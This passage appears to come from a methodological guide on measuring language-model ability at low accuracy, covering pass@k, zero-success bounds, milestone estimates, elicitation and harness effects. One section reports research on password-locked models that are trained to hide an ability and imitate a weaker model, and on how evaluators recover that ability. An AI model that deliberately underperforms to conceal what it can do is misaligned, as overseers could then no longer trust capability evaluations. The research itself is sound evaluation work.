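If the test is sound, the researcher can move to an easier level of the same task. This requires a difficulty ladder, a series of levels that differ in one respect, such as the number of steps. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) built one from formal grammars, which are sets of rules for generating strings of symbols. The task is to determine whether a grammar can generate a given string, and *RELIC* varied the size of the grammar and the length of the string. Most of the eight models, tested in April and May 2025, did well on small grammars and short strings, but all fell to near chance on large grammars. The models also switched from working through the rules to guessing. A finding from the easy levels may therefore describe a method that the model doesn't use at the hard ones.

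The difficulty level can even determine the direction of a result. When Shojaee and colleagues compared models with and without extended reasoning, the models without it did as well or better on easy puzzles. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, and both kinds of model scored zero on the hardest. A researcher who tested only the hardest puzzles would have found no difference because of a floor effect, and if they had then switched to the easiest, they might have concluded that reasoning was useless.

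In the arithmetic experiment, the researcher could shorten the chains. If every step is equally hard, a model that solves 50% of six-step chains should solve about 56% of five-step chains, 63% of four-step chains and 71% of three-step chains. The researcher would therefore have to cut the chains to three steps to pass a 70% gate. But the hypothesis would then be about three-step chains, which the model may be able to solve without writing out any steps. A small drop in accuracy on those chains would be weak evidence about six-step chains.

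Switching to a stronger model keeps the task but changes which model the result is about. This is fine if the hypothesis concerns language models in general, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know about a particular model, perhaps because their company uses it. Models can also react in opposite ways to the same change. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, switching reasoning off and increasing the token limit raised SmolLM3-3B's score on GSM8K by 10.8 points but lowered Intern-S1-mini's by 28.7 points.

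Adding items is the only one of these remedies that changes neither the task nor the model. It is practical at a base accuracy of 30% but not at 12%. At 12%, losing half the above-chance accuracy is a drop of only one percentage point, and detecting it takes more than 14,000 items. A scoring fault that marked one extra answer in a hundred as wrong in just one condition would create a false drop of the same size, and adding items would only make that drop look more certain.

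The researcher could also use a finer measure, such as how many steps the model gets right before its first error. This tests whether the ban makes the model worse at the steps, rather than whether the model gives fewer correct answers. Better prompts, worked examples or training can sometimes raise accuracy, but the result then applies to the model with that help.

Finally, the researcher can stop the experiment. This leaves the hypothesis untested but avoids spending money on an uninformative comparison, and the low base accuracy is still worth publishing.

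### A decision rule for the arithmetic experiment

Vaccaro gives an example of a registered rule for changing the design after a pilot. If pilot accuracy is below 20%, "we will increase context length by 500 tokens", and if it is above 90%, "we will use more difficult items from the backup set". She offers this only as an illustration, and a real plan would need to set the lower limit relative to chance. On a test with four options, a model guessing at random would score about 25%, so it would not trigger the change. Researchers would also need to specify what they will do if accuracy is still too low after the change.

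The registered rule for the arithmetic experiment might look like the one below, where model A is the one in the original plan and model B is a stronger one that the plan also names.

| Stage | Requirement | If the requirement isn't met |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Answer key | Two separately written programs agree on the answer to every item. | Correct the error and generate new items. |
| 2. Format | With each prompt, model A returns the right digit on at least 48 of 50 items that simply state the digit. | Reword the prompt once and try 50 new items. After a second failure, stop. |
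| 3. Scoring | A person reads 30 pilot answers that the parser scored as right and 30 that it scored as wrong, and disagrees with at most one. | Correct the parser and check 60 other answers. |
| 4. First gate | Model A solves at least 140 of 200 six-step chains. | With 98 to 139 correct, go to stage 5. With fewer, go to stage 6. |
| 5. Easier level | Model A solves at least 140 of 200 three-step chains. | Go to stage 6. |
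| 6. Stronger model | Model B passes the format check and solves at least 140 of 200 six-step chains. | Stop and report the hypothesis as not tested. |
| 7. Main run | 500 new chains, using the first model and chain length to pass. | An inconclusive result stands. |

The cut-off of 98 comes from the calculation for shorter chains. A model that solves less than 49% of six-step chains would probably solve less than 70% of three-step chains, so testing it on the shorter chains would waste an attempt. The model that solved 54 would go straight to stage 6.

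For stages 4 to 6, the plan should also require the researcher to fix the cause and repeat the stage once with new items if more than four of the 200 answers are cut off or unreadable. This applies even if the model passed, because fixing the test only after a disappointing score would bias scores upwards. None of these three stages includes the ban on working, so the researcher can't choose repairs that would make the drop larger or smaller.

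Every attempt uses new items because the researcher may have tailored a repair to the old ones, and because a model that narrowly missed the threshold might pass a rerun by luck. A model can still pass by luck on new items, so the number of attempts is limited. If the true accuracy were 65% at each of the three gates, the chance of passing at least one would be about 22%.

### Reporting a failed gate

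If both models fall short of the required accuracy, the report might read: "Model A solved 54 of 200 six-step chains and model B solved 121, against a required 140. We did not test the hypothesis." It should also list every repair, with the scores before and after. It should not say that forbidding the models to write out their working had no effect.

*What Does a Harness Repair?* uses separate labels for different reasons why a test couldn't work. One hypothesis was about the source of accuracy gains, so the study marked a comparison "not tested" unless accuracy had clearly risen. Five of 12 comparisons received this label. Another hypothesis predicted fewer cut-off answers, and the label was "no room" if fewer than 5% of answers were cut off to begin with. A third label, "not evaluable", applied when a deliberately introduced error couldn't have changed accuracy by more than 5 points. The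 study used "inconclusive" only when the test could have worked but the data didn't settle the question.

The first of these gates checked the gain in accuracy, not base accuracy, but it prevented a similar mistake. Intern-S1-mini's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 28.7 points, yet the statistic for the hypothesis was strongly positive. Without the gate, the study would have counted this loss as support for an explanation of gains.

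*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026), a preprint on whether models compute intermediate values that they don't write down, calls a test "unscorable" if its accuracy gate or positive control fails. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 78% on one test, below the required 80%, so Merin discarded that test and used Mistral-7B instead. Merin chose the replacement after learning that the first model had failed, which leaves some room for picking a convenient one. Merin disclosed this and had already committed to the statistic, but naming a backup model in advance would have been better.

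Merin also had to replace a test whose positive control failed. The test compared how accurately a probe could read different values from a model's internal state, and it failed to detect a value that the model was certainly computing. The probe read even random functions of the inputs with 99% to 100% accuracy, which left no room for the computed value to score higher. Merin designed a new measure, froze it, and then judged it only on two controls that had not been used to design it. A researcher who changes the measure after a failed gate should do the same.

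### What a score at the floor can show

A preregistered pilot experiment called Numberwang shows what can be concluded when most models score near zero. Eleven models tried to discover ten hidden rules of varying difficulty about lists of whole numbers, such as "there are no repeated numbers in the list". For each rule, a model saw three lists that followed it, proposed lists of its own, learned whether those followed it, and then stated the rule. Four models discovered none of the rules and five discovered one. OpenAI's o1-preview discovered three, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet discovered four.

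The successes are more informative than the failures, because a model is unlikely to state the right rule by guessing. The two best models had seven successes between them, which is good evidence that models of that generation could sometimes do the task. A few may have come from memory, since one rule resembled a well-known number sequence that probably appears often in training data. Claude's score may also slightly overstate its ability, because the researchers had developed the prompt mainly with Claude, and it found only three rules in each of two reruns.

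The other nine models' scores are too low to rank them. A score of zero out of ten is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%, and a score of one with up to about 45%. Even the gap between Claude and a model that discovered nothing could be luck. If two models were equally good, and there were exactly four rules that one solved and the other didn't, the same model would solve all four about one time in eight.

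Scores of zero also don't show that a model can't discover rules. In about a quarter of cases, mostly with smaller models, the output wasn't in the required format, so the model failed regardless of its reasoning. The researchers also noticed that models rarely tried to disprove their own ideas, despite repeated instructions to do so. This plausibly explains many of the failures, but the pilot couldn't have tested it by removing the instructions, because most models succeeded at most once and their scores had little room to fall.

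In the psychologist Peter Wason's original version of the experiment, only about 20% of people found the rule, so a low score doesn't mean that the models were worse than people, either. Wason's rule was easy, but he had deliberately given people a misleading example. The researchers called their pilot results ambiguous and planned a larger experiment. The two best models in the pilot date from September and October 2024, so its scores don't show how well current models would do. Anyone repeating the pilot would need new rules, because its ten rules are now public and may have entered the training data.

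## Measuring ability when correct answers are rare

A model that fails every attempt may still have a small chance of success. If its true success rate is 1%, it will fail 100 independent attempts in a row about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). After zero successes in *n* attempts, the upper 95% limit is the success rate at which a run of *n* failures would happen only 5% of the time:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

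If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its success rate is 2.95%. For *n* failed attempts, 3/*n* is usually close enough. A two-sided 95% interval has a slightly higher upper end, 3.6% for 100 attempts. To rule out a success rate above 0.1%, the researcher needs about 3,000 attempts without a success.

Repeated failures on one item support a different conclusion from single failures on many items. A hundred failures on one chain put an upper bound on the model's success rate on that chain, while one failure on each of 100 random chains bounds only the average rate across chains of that kind. In the second case, the model might still reliably solve one in 50 of these chains, because a random sample of 100 would include no solvable chain about 13% of the time.

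In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a report on small coding agents, the original agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Two modified versions solved seven of those 83 tasks at least once. The report does not count this as evidence that the modifications gave the agent new abilities, because the original agent would probably have solved a few of the 83 with more runs. A task with a 10% success rate goes unsolved in eight runs 43% of the time.

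### Repeated sampling and pass@k

A researcher can look for rare successes by sampling many answers to each item. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so a model with a 1% success rate has a pass@100 of about 63%.

The researcher has to estimate this from *n* attempts, of which *c* are correct. Simply putting *c*/*n* in place of *p* gives results that are too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) uses an unbiased estimator instead:

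pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and the fraction is the chance that *k* answers drawn at random from the *n* are all wrong. With *n* = 20, *c* = 1 and *k* = 10, the fraction is 92,378/184,756, so pass@10 is 0.5, because a random half of the 20 answers has an even chance of including the only correct one. Treating *c*/*n* as each answer's chance of being correct would give 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40.

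An estimate based on one success is very uncertain. One correct answer in 20 is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.1% to 25%, and so with a pass@10 from about 1% to 94%. Averaging over hundreds of items gives a much more precise estimate.

The formula also assumes independent attempts. At temperature 0 the model would give nearly the same answer 20 times, and pass@20 would be little higher than ordinary accuracy. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes another mistake, which is applying the formula to a single program's test cases as if each were a separate attempt.

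### Lucky guesses

In the arithmetic experiment, 20 random guesses include the right digit about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), so a model that can't do arithmetic would pass a 70% gate based on pass@20 by guessing. *INFUSER* (2026), a study of a training method, leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@*k* comparison because of this problem.

The 88% assumes the model guesses all ten digits equally often, which real models may not do. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) estimates that when Llama-3.2-1B guesses on a question with four options, it picks A 90% of the time. If it splits the rest equally among B, C and D, at least one of 20 guesses is right about 62% of the time, compared with 99.7% for even guessing. A researcher can check for guessing by scoring the model's answers twice, once against each item's correct answer and once against the correct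 answer to a different, randomly chosen item. If the model is only guessing, the two scores will be about the same.

Another solution is to require more than one success. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) propose Cover@τ in *Beyond Pass@k*, an earlier paper with the same main title. Cover@τ is the share of items that a model answers correctly in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They compare two imaginary models with 50% accuracy. Model A has a 50% chance of solving each item on each attempt. Model B always solves half of the items and never solves the rest. With ten attempts, A's pass@10 is 99.9% and B's is 50%. With τ set to 80%, A's Cover@τ is zero and B's is 50%.

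Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@*k* is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@*k* = ∫₀¹ *k*(1 − τ)^(*k* − 1) Cover@τ dτ

At *k* = 1, all thresholds have equal weight. At *k* = 100, thresholds below 3% have about 95% of the weight, so pass@100 contains almost no information about reliable success.

On a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, their untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached a pass@*k* of 100% with 8,192 attempts. On a harder version of the set, it beat specially trained models when very rare successes counted, but its score fell sharply when they raised τ to 2.5%. Guessing evenly among 30 answers would be right 3.3% of the time, so a threshold meant to exclude guessing must be higher. In the arithmetic experiment, the researcher could require six correct answers out of 20, which random guessing would produce for about 1% of chains.

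### Whether a high pass@k shows an existing ability

Researchers disagree about pass@*k* mainly in connection with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the mathematics set Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made correct answers more frequent without adding new abilities, and had left the models unable to solve some problems they could solve before.

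Yue and colleagues also checked for lucky guesses by reading the models' reasoning. On each of 25 GSM8K problems, the original model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer had sound reasoning. The same was true of five out of six hard competition problems, leaving out one unclear case. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that original models frequently reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, and it counts an attempt as a success only if the answer is correct and the reasoning passes a check. Both findings can be true, since a model may produce one sound solution among many flawed ones. But Yue and colleagues checked only about 30 problems.

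Later results are mixed. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. If the test had 30 problems, that drop is a single problem, from 20 solved to 19. *AuXSpec* (2026) found a much larger difference in favor of training. On 300 problems on writing formal specifications for programs, the trained model solved 33 within 256 attempts that the starting model did not, while the starting model solved one that the trained model did not.

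*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives clearer evidence that training can do more than bring out abilities a model already has. Qwen3-4B almost never solved one family of puzzles, even with repeated attempts. After training that first rewarded partial solutions and then only complete ones, it solved nearly all of them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) suggests why results differ. Training produced new combinations of skills in models that already had the component skills. But it added little to a model that had instead memorized examples of the combined task, since that model needed only about 32 attempts to match its trained version.

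Claiming that the original model lacks an ability requires a large *k*, the number of attempts per task. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) treats pass@8 as a test of whether any of a model's possible outputs contains a correct line of reasoning, but eight attempts would miss a solution with a 1% success rate 92% of the time. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better with two attempts than the original model did with 16, and concludes that training taught the agent something new. The gain is large, but 16 attempts would still miss a solution with a 5% success rate 44% of the time.

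More attempts can't make up for a missing tool. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports an untrained agent's scores under different limits on tool use. On one set of questions, the agent solved 3% within 64 attempts (pass@64) without tools, but 31% on the first attempt when it could use a tool once.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that the problems a model stops solving after training are mainly those it originally solved rarely, in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. It uses one set of attempts to identify these problems and another to measure the loss. If it used the same attempts for both, regression to the mean would look like a loss caused by training.

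A high pass@*k* shows that a model can produce correct answers under the tested conditions, but Harding and Sharadin count this as an ability only if the model succeeds reliably. A model that writes a correct program once in 256 attempts becomes reliable if it can run tests and keep the program that passes. If nobody can tell which of the 256 answers is right, the model is of little use for the task.

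### Answer probabilities and partial credit

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token before choosing one. Researchers with access to these probabilities can measure how close the model came to the right answer. Suppose two models both give the wrong digit, but the first assigned 35% to the correct digit and 40% to the one it chose, while the second assigned only 1% to the correct digit. A small improvement could make the first model right.

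The probability a model assigns to the correct digit can rise even if the model gets no better at arithmetic. A model that tends to begin its answer with a word might assign a total of only 1% to the ten digits and 0.1% to the correct one. A prompt that makes it begin with a digit would raise the correct digit's probability to 10%, which is chance level. To avoid this, the researcher can divide the probability of the correct digit by the total for all ten digits.

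Answer probabilities are much less useful for long answers. If a model assigns 90% to each token of a 200-token solution, the whole solution has a probability of less than one in a billion, even though the model might nearly always solve the problem using different wording. Written working causes a similar problem, because the probability of the final digit depends on the working before it.

Partial credit scores an incomplete solution, for example by the number of steps before the first error or the share of test cases a program passes. It can distinguish a model that fails at the sixth step from one that fails at the first. But a model can earn partial credit without getting closer to a solution. For example, if the correct answer is "no" in half of the test cases, a program that always returns "no" passes half of them.

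*RL Grokking Recipe* shows that partial credit can rise even when a model can't solve the puzzles. When the model was rewarded for the share of test cases it passed, that share rose for about 100 training steps and then levelled off, while fewer than 0.01% of attempts passed every test. The partial progress was still useful, because it gave the model a starting point from which training on complete solutions could succeed.

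### Milestones and expert help

Complete successes are especially rare when AI agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, attempt long tasks. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) proposed two ways to estimate these success rates. In the milestone method, the researcher divides a task into stages, starts the agent at each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the stages' success rates. If an agent passes each of two stages 5% of the time, its overall success rate is 0.25%, and 100 complete runs would probably contain no success. Running each stage 100 times would produce about five successes per stage, and the resulting estimate would have roughly a tenth of the variance of one based on 100 complete runs.

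In the second method, the agent generates several possible next actions at each step, ordered from most to least probable, and an expert picks the first that would make progress. If the expert picks the option in position *i*, the method assigns that step a probability of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). It then multiplies these probabilities over all steps.

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested both methods on ten tasks that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o could sometimes complete. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and compared the results with the methods' estimates. The table shows six of the ten tasks.

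| Task | Success, every milestone required | Success, final answer only | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing and running a script | 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Debugging a program | 30% | 40% | 36% | 5% |
| Working out who gave no gift | 38% | 48% | 32% | 2% |
| Following clues through folders | 46% | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Calculating volumes of freon | 58% | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
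| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

The milestone estimates were accurate when a run had to reach every milestone in order, with the measured rate outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on only one task. When only the final answer mattered, the estimates were too low on all ten tasks, and seven of the measured rates were outside the interval. Agents had found routes to the answer that did not go through the milestones. Some of the seven misses were tiny, but on the freon task the agent succeeded 91% of the time, compared with an estimate of 56%.

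The milestone method is mainly meant for estimating rare successes, and only the script task tested it on one. Its estimate there was 30 times lower than the success rate for final answers. The agent had passed the first stage in only seven of 100 attempts, and those solutions were poor, so the second stage had bad starting points. Starting the second stage from a human-written solution raised the estimate to 4.3%, which was too high.

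The expert method failed because its formula gives a step a probability of only 1/2 even when every option is good and the expert picks the first. Eight such steps give 1/256, or 0.4%, which matches the estimate for the eight-stage doubling task. The agent completed that task 96% of the time. Højmark and colleagues also had the expert count the options that would make progress, and used their share of all the options as the step's success rate. This gave 98% for the doubling task but only 24% for the freon task.

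The milestone method is better justified when a task has one prescribed route. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied a similar idea to Tower of Hanoi, estimating the success rate per move from a random sample of moves, each starting from a correct position. The prompt specified the strategy, so the correct move was always known. The error rate stayed roughly constant as the number of disks increased.

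In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked what it means if an agent fails every run at every milestone. In one task used by Phuong and colleagues, two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Phuong and colleagues put the chance of completing the task in a single run below one in 2,700. But an agent in the real world might try many times, and its chance of success then depends on what it loses when it fails.

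Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues counted each try at a milestone as one attempt and calculated how many attempts an agent could make while they remained 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing was at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the limit is 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is 10, because it needs four successes in total rather than four in a row. Both figures assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in real use than in the test. This assumption can't be checked with the test, and it would be false if the agent learned from its mistakes or found another route.

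### The dispute over emergent abilities

If a finer measure shows progress where accuracy shows none, it may have detected an ability early, or it may be measuring something else. Researchers have debated this about larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

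Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps might be a mirage created by the choice of measure. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument, accuracy can jump while the probability of the correct tokens improves smoothly. In the arithmetic example, if models of increasing size get 50%, 70%, 90% and 99% of steps right, they get every step right in 2%, 12%, 53% and 94% of six-step chains. Someone who saw only the chain scores might think the third model had suddenly acquired a new ability.

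*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others. For example, models trained in the same way from different random starting points can split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model can't solve at all unless it has a minimum number of layers, and calls this a "very strong counterargument" to Schaeffer and colleagues. The result shows that real thresholds can exist, but one artificial problem doesn't show that the jumps reported for language models were real thresholds too.

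Researchers should use a smooth measure such as single-step accuracy to predict when models will manage six-step chains, because it rises long before chain accuracy does. They still need chain accuracy to tell whether a model can do six-step chains now. A model that solves 2% of them can't do them reliably, however good it is at single steps.

Researchers can partly test whether a finer measure can stand in for accuracy. Before using the number of correct steps as evidence about chains the model almost never solves, they could try it on chains of three or four steps, where both measures are informative. If models with more correct steps don't also solve more of these chains, the measure is tracking something other than the ability to solve them. Even if they do, the relationship may break down on longer chains, as it did for the puzzles in *RL Grokking Recipe*.

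### What to register for each measure

The plan should name the measure and limit the claim to what that measure can support.

| Measure | What the plan must fix | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Zero successes | Number of attempts, how they are divided among items, and the confidence level | The success rate under these conditions is below a stated limit. |
| Pass@*k* | *n*, *k*, temperature, tools, the answer checker and the comparison with guessing | The model finds a correct answer to this share of items within *k* attempts. |
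| Cover@τ | τ, set above the guessing rate, and the number of attempts per item | The model solves this share of items at least this reliably. |
| Answer probability | Accepted wordings, the alternatives to compare, and any working placed before the answer | The model favours the correct answer more in one condition than in another. |
| Partial credit | The marking scheme and the score of a trivial answer | The model completes this much of the task, though it may be unable to finish. |
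| Milestones | The stages, their order, the starting states and the number of runs at each | The model completes the task by this route at about this rate. |
| Expert help | The number of options, the expert's instructions and the scoring formula | The model needs this much help. The score is not a success rate. |

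## Other ways to show that a task is within a model's ability

A model that solves 27% of six-step chains may still be able to do them. The prompt may be poor, the answer format may cause trouble, or the task's layout may be unfamiliar to the model. Researchers can look for a hidden ability by trying better prompts or further training, simplifying parts of the test unrelated to the ability, comparing the task with a control, or predicting success from the model's results on other tasks. Each method can also wrongly suggest that a model has an ability.

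### Elicitation

METR's guidelines on elicitation distinguish spurious bottlenecks, which a modest amount of prompting or training would remove, from real ones, which would remain. Refusals and mistakes in a tool's syntax are examples of spurious bottlenecks. In the arithmetic experiment, a model that writes "eight" instead of "8" has a spurious bottleneck, while one that loses track of the running total probably has a real one. The researcher reads the failed attempts, removes the spurious bottlenecks and tests the model again on new items.

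The split leaves a lot to judgement, because a researcher who wants the model to pass can call almost any failure spurious. The plan should therefore list which failures count as spurious and which fixes the researcher may try.

Researchers normally can't check whether elicitation has found everything a model can do, because they don't know how much there was to find. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made this check possible by deliberately hiding an ability. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't, then tried to recover the ability without the password. The model's accuracy with the password showed how much they could hope to recover.

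The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and answering the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. On tasks with long answers, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden accuracy. MMLU took a few hundred examples, probably because a multiple-choice answer contains little information. On bug explanations, training never fully restored the accuracy the models had with the password. Locked models trained on lower-quality examples, written by the weaker Llama 7B, did better than Llama 7B itself but often stayed well below their accuracy with the password, and adding more examples didn't help.

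Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can write good examples but somebody can tell whether an answer is right. It recovered most of the hidden accuracy on programs and bug explanations, using roughly 26,000 to 32,000 marked answers. It did much worse on mathematics because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at competition mathematics that there were few correct answers to reward. This kind of elicitation is therefore less reliable when accuracy is low, which is when researchers most need it.

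The hidden abilities in these experiments were probably easier to recover than natural ones would be. On most of the tasks, the locked model learned its hidden answers by imitating a copy of the same model that Greenblatt and colleagues had trained for the task, which may have made the ability unusually easy to bring out. They also added the lock to models that had already finished their initial training. In a separate test with tiny models, unlocking took two to four times as many examples when the lock had been there from the start of training. A model could therefore still have an ability even if a few examples fail to raise its accuracy.

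### Revealing an ability or teaching it

The password experiments measure how often elicitation reveals an ability the model already has. Training can teach a model something new, so a researcher also needs to know how often elicitation seems to reveal an ability that the model didn't have before training.

Greenblatt and colleagues allow a prompt as long as it doesn't itself provide the ability. It is reasonable to ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but not to include a French–English dictionary, because a model that knew no French could then translate the words. In the arithmetic experiment, the prompt could reasonably tell the model to "keep track of the running total", but if it listed the answer to every possible step, the model could mostly look up the answers instead of calculating them.

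Training has no clear line between teaching a model an ability and bringing out one it already has, but some results, such as improvement from very few examples, are hard to explain as teaching. A single program doesn't contain enough information to teach a model to program. In the password study, Greenblatt and colleagues made the weak model by training Pythia-1B on the strong model's answers to about 380 programming problems, a tenth of the set. It remained much weaker, while one example was often enough to unlock the larger model. This comparison is rough because the two models differ in size and earlier training. A stricter test would give the same examples to a similar model that is known to lack the ability.

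Another way is to check whether training also improves the model's answers to questions that the examples don't cover. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on examples from one area of mathematics, accuracy rose just as much in the other areas. Training on some MMLU subjects also raised accuracy on others, though less evenly. Examples about biology can't teach a model history, so the training must have brought out something that the model already had. By contrast, the small models in Karmim and colleagues' study improved only on questions about the people in the extra training text, which suggests that the text taught them the answers.

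As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on the weak model's own answers. Accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks, even though those answers were bad examples. The models can hardly have learned the tasks from them, so it is more likely that further training of any kind weakened the lock.

A test of learning is hard to interpret if the training tasks are too similar to the test or unrelated to it. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents improve with experience on business tasks, has 24 groups of tasks, each with five for training and five for testing. If the training tasks demonstrate the exact procedure that the test requires, the agent may improve by reusing a template. If they are unrelated to the test, a lack of improvement shows only that they taught nothing useful for it. *GDPevo* therefore specifies which parts of each test have a basis in the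 training tasks, what knowledge should carry over, and what changes.

In the arithmetic experiment, the researcher could train the model on 50 single-step sums in the required answer format and then test it on six-step chains. If accuracy rose from 27% to 75%, the training could not have taught the model to chain steps, because none of the examples contained a chain. It must have fixed another problem, such as how the model formatted its answers. If accuracy rose only after training on thousands of six-step chains, the researcher could say that the model can learn the task, but not that it could already do it.

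### One model with two harnesses

Elicitation can also involve changing the harness, the program that passes information between a model and a task and determines what the model can see and remember. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people.

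The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by compaction, which replaces older material with a summary. ARC Prize tested both harnesses with six settings for how much the model reasons.

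| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different rows. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the difference between the headline scores.

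OpenAI had reported a similar gap in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI gives only one score for both changes together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. OpenAI also has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra show that the harness does affect them.

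Lost reasoning is a spurious bottleneck if the claim is that Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, because the model can do this almost perfectly when it keeps its reasoning. But if the claim is that Astra can play from its own brief notes, keeping notes is part of the task and 62.7% is the relevant score. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the scores with the Provider Adapter are enough to show that Astra has the ability to play these games. However, models should be compared under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

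The harness can also determine whether an experiment detects an effect. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether more reasoning helps Astra play. With the Standard harness, scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%, and more reasoning clearly helps from low effort upwards. With the Provider Adapter, every score is between 96.7% and 99.9%, a ceiling effect that would make reasoning look irrelevant. The plan for such an experiment should therefore name the harness and its memory settings, and the competence gate should use the same harness as the main run.

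If the harness changes enough, the experiment tests a different system. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a set-up called PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run code, and it built its own search programs and planning tools. ARC Prize treats those results as the performance of the model and its tools together. In the arithmetic experiment, a model with a calculator would probably solve every chain, but its score wouldn't show whether it needs written working.

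### Lowering the demands of the test

A test can require things unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure, such as understanding an awkward question or producing an answer in a particular form. Developmental psychologists call these task demands. A young child may fail a reasoning test because the question is confusing, but pass when the experimenter only watches where the child looks.

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether such demands hurt weaker language models more than stronger ones. They tested each ability in two ways, using 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters that had only been pretrained.

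| Ability | Higher demands | Lower demands |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing patterns of digits | Write the answer | Give the right answer a higher probability than the other listed answers |
| Solving problems with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Give the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Give the word a high probability directly after the passage |
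| Recognizing grammatical sentences | Say which of two sentences is more grammatical | Give the grammatical sentence a higher probability |

The lower-demand version generally gave better results, and the difference between the versions tended to shrink as models got larger. The Pythia family was the main exception. On grammar, Pythia and OLMo models of every size scored close to the 50% expected from guessing when asked which sentence was better. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B on the digit patterns and the word predictions at ten points during its training. The lower-demand versions showed the ability earlier on both tasks.

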